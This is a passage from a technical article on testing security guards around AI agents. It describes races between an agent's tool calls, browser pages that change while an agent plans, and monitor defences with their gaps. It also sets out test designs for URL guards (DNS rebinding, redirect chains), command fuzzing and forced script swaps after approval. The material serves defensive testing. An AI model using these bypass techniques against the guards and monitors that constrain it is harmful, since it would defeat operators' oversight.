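In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams sharing no code or owner would all produce it. The five repairs support that prediction. Google's advisory credits him, but much of the detail about the other organisations comes from his own account. He also says that five US federal MCP servers still have open findings. Calculating a rate would also require the number of servers he examined and found safe.

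Well-funded coding agents also have faults that attackers can exploit during ordinary use. Rashidi reports that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking competition, demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that needed an unsafe or permission-free mode, as well as prompts that only made a model produce forbidden text.

### Gaps between an agent's own tool calls

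Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench to study what can change between two of an agent's tool calls. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with banking, Slack, travel and office tools. They removed the prompt injection tasks and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66.

Each task has a reference sequence of tool calls that completes it. The researchers read these sequences and labelled a task vulnerable if an early call read something that a later call relied on staying the same. For example, someone else could book a free hour in a calendar after the agent finds it but before the agent books it. The researchers labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable.

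This kind of label means only that a change between the calls could matter, not that an attacker could make the change or would gain from it. In the calendar example, the result might be two meetings at the same time.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences:

- **Prompt rewriting:** A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check something first and act on it later.
- **Monitoring:** GPT-4o reads the descriptions of the tools and marks pairs that could form a risky sequence. A monitor stops the agent before it completes such a pair.
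- **Tool fusing:** The software combines a risky pair into one tool, so the model doesn't have to think between the two calls.

| Measurement | Defence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable plans, out of 66 | Prompt rewriting | 55 | 53 |
| Average gap between risky calls | All three | 1.77 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Executed runs containing a vulnerability | All three | 12% | 8% |

The monitor detected 25% of vulnerable sequences when it read the reference sequences, and 14% when it read the ones the agent generated. Its overall accuracy score was 0.62 on the first set and 0.57 on the second, where guessing gives 0.5. It performed badly because it considered only the tools' descriptions, while the researchers also considered what the user asked for.

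The figures in the table measure different things and can't be combined. The 55 vulnerable plans are 83% of the total, but only 12% of executed runs counted as vulnerable, and Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference. The 12% may include only the runs that the monitor detected. If it detected 14% of the 55 vulnerable plans, that would be about eight, or 12% of 66. The reduction to 8% would then mean that it detected about five runs instead of eight, and most of the vulnerable runs would be uncounted. This is a guess based on the arithmetic, but it's a reason not to quote the 12% as a measure of how safe agents are.

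The reduction in the gap is clearer, and a gap 22 times shorter makes an accidental change much less likely to fall inside it. It helps less against an attacker who can detect the first call and respond automatically. For the calendar, it would be better for the service to accept the booking only if the hour is still free, which combines the check and the action. Many web services can do this with the HTTP header `If-Match`, which makes the server reject an update if the record has changed since the caller read it.

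### Web pages that change while an agent plans

A later study, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open-source agents that control a browser or a whole computer. Such an agent looks at a page, spends several seconds deciding what to do, and then acts, though the page may have changed in the meantime. The researchers wrote nine test pages that changed at fixed times and added five cases on real websites.

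| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription box appears over the link the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket's price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy | 10 of 10 |
| Time limit | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Across all 14 cases, the agents failed 125 of 140 times, or 89%. The three agents that resisted layout changes, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, select a page element instead of clicking at a screen position, so a box in front of a link doesn't redirect the click. This works much like pinning a file by its descriptor. In both cases the content can still change, so the agent may press the right button after the price next to it has changed.

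These results are stronger evidence than a label, because the page did change and the agent did act wrongly. But 89% isn't the failure rate for ordinary browsing, since the test pages were designed to change while the agent was planning. An expired password also differs from a misdirected click, because it stops the task without making the agent do something else.

Jiang and colleagues also built a defence. While the agent plans, a monitor uses two standard browser features to detect changes to the page. One reports changes to the page's structure and text, and the other reports changes in the size of its elements. If either has reported a change by the time the agent is ready to act, the monitor cancels the action and alerts the user.

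The monitor was tested on one agent, which ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the monitor, the agent failed every case, and adding a warning to its instructions made no measurable difference. With the monitor, it never failed. But with only ten runs per case, the true failure rate for any single case could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), because 0.74^10 is about 0.05.

The monitor leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the action, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't predict when this gap will occur. That is reasonable if the page receives no warning, but some agents move the mouse pointer before they click, and a script on the page can detect the movement. The researchers would prefer browsers to offer a single operation that checks a condition and acts only if it holds.

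The monitor also responds to harmless changes, such as advertisements that refresh. On a news page where this happens every few seconds, an agent that needs 10 seconds to plan might never be able to act.

### Testing URL checks

Testing an agent's URL checks requires a domain with its own name server, a few web servers and a record of the addresses the agent connects to. These can all run on an isolated network, where a failed test does no harm. The tester can give a machine on that network any address, including one that the checks will accept as public.

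The record of connections should come from the network or the test servers, because the guard's own log contains the address it checked, which may not be the one the HTTP library connected to. The name server should also log every query.

| Test | What the tester arranges | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | The first lookup gives a permitted address, and later lookups give a forbidden one | No connection to the forbidden address |
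| Mixed answer | One lookup gives a permitted IPv4 address and a forbidden IPv6 address | No connection to the forbidden address |
| Failed lookup | The first lookup times out, returns an error or contains no addresses, and the next gives a forbidden address | The guard refuses |
| Redirect | One hop in a chain leads to a forbidden address | The agent connects only to the earlier hops |
| Credentials | A permitted site redirects to another permitted site while the tool holds a fake key | The second site never receives the key |
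| Forbidden name | The URL contains a host outside the allowlist | The name server receives no query |

The forbidden address should lead to a test server that only records connections. Each run needs a new host name so that a cached answer from an earlier run can't affect it. The name server should count IPv4 and IPv6 queries separately. Programs often request both at once, so a server that changed its answer after the first query of either type could do so in the middle of a single lookup.

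The redirect test has to cover every hop, because PraisonAI's crawler checked the first URL correctly but didn't check the later ones. If the guard allows five redirects, any of them can lead to the forbidden destination. That destination can also take several forms, such as a name that resolves to a private address, a numeric private address, an IPv6 address containing a private IPv4 address, or a URL with a forbidden scheme. Testing these four forms at each redirect takes 20 tests, and one more should check that the guard blocks a sixth redirect.

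The tester should run the same tests on an ordinary HTTP client without a guard. This client should reach the forbidden address. If it doesn't, something else is blocking the attack, perhaps a firewall or a DNS cache, and a pass with the guard is little evidence that the guard works. In Jackson and colleagues' experiment, a DNS cache blocked the attack on Mac OS.

### Giving two parsers the same input

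The differential fuzzing that Kallus and Smith used on URL parsers can also test a guard. Here it compares what the guard approved with what then happened:

```
for each input:
    approved = guard(input)
    if approved is "refused": go to the next input
    actual = run_and_record(input)
    report a fault unless actual equals approved
```

`run_and_record` passes a URL to the real HTTP library and records the host and port the library tries to contact. For a command, the tester replaces every permitted program with a harmless recorder that saves its argument vector, working directory and environment, then exits. The recorder has to run in a disposable environment because a shell can change files before it starts any program.

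Testers can start with ordinary URLs and commands from the agent's logs. A program then makes small random changes to them, such as adding a quote, a bracket, a backslash or an unusual space. Any difference between the approved action and the recorded one is a fault, so nobody has to decide in advance whether an input is dangerous.

The tester should repeat this with every shell and operating system the agent supports. A guard that parses commands the way bash does may parse them differently from zsh, and batch files on Windows need their own tests.

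### Forcing a change between check and use

It's tempting to test for file races by attacking the tool thousands of times and counting the successes. The result depends on how good the attack is, though, as it did for Dean and Hu's repeated checks. It is more informative to pause the tool after its check, make the change, and let the tool continue:

1. The tester writes a script, `report.sh`, that prints "old".
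2. The tool checks the script and pauses.
3. The tester replaces the script with one that prints "new".
4. The tool continues.

The tool passes if it refuses or prints "old", and fails if it prints "new". The test gives the attacker perfect timing, so one run is enough to show whether the tool handles that change at that point.

The tester should repeat the test with other changes: writing into the existing file, pointing a parent directory's link somewhere else, putting another program earlier in PATH, changing an environment variable, and editing a file that the script loads. The tool will often fail the last test, and the failure shows the operator which files the approval doesn't cover.

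The position of the pause also matters, because a tool might detect a change made while a person was reading the approval prompt but miss one made after it computed the script's hash. Developers can add a pause after approval, after opening the file, after hashing it, and just before starting the program. Testing each of the six changes at each of these four points gives 24 tests. The pauses belong only in a test version of the tool, since an attacker could use them in a released one.

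The test pages by Jiang and colleagues are a good model for testing browser agents. Each page changes at a fixed time, the instruction is unambiguous, and a program determines from the final page whether the agent succeeded. A tester could add a page that changes when the mouse pointer moves. They could also add one where an existing element moves over a button without changing size, because a monitor that reports only changes in size might miss it.

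### Measuring wrongly refused actions

The tester also has to run legitimate actions and count how many the guard refuses, because a guard that refuses everything would pass every test described so far.

Even a low rate of wrong refusals can interrupt a lot of work. Suppose a coding task takes 50 actions, and the guard wrongly refuses each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The probability of at least one wrong refusal is

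1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%.

To show with 95% confidence that a check wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of legitimate actions, a tester would need to run it on about 300 randomly chosen legitimate actions and see no refusals.

These actions should come from records of real work, because developers tend to write tidy examples. Real work includes file names with spaces, commit messages with apostrophes, sites that redirect from `http` to `https`, and networks that use only IPv6. The tester can add rare cases but should report them separately, or they will distort the overall rate.

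The results should also separate refusals from approval prompts. A prompt delays a developer by a few seconds, but in an unattended run it should count as a refusal. Recording whether the agent finished the task another way is also useful. If a guard refuses `echo $WHO` and the model then retries with the actual value, the refusal has done very little harm.

### Why a guard can pass and still fail later

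Tests cover only the attacks that someone included. Rashidi points out that researchers usually test isolation and access-control systems against attacks they constructed themselves, and that failure rates can be much higher when the test material comes from real deployments, as with ShellSieve's denylists. Developers can reduce this problem by having someone else write some of the tests and adding a test for each newly published fault in similar software.

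Testing one tool also doesn't cover the other tools in the same product. If JPMorgan's developers had tested only the fetch tool that had the allowlist, that tool could have passed every test while the other one fetched any URL. Testers should therefore list every part of the product that can open a connection or start a program, including link previews, login pages, update checks and the code that starts MCP servers. Running the product on a network that records all traffic can reveal parts that the developers forgot.

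A pass also applies only to the configuration tested. A new version of the HTTP library may look up names differently, and an operator may add a proxy or turn on an unattended mode. The changing name server, the recorder program and the forced pauses can all run automatically, so developers can repeat the tests before each release and whenever a library changes. Operators should also run them on their own installations, because their settings may differ from the developers'.
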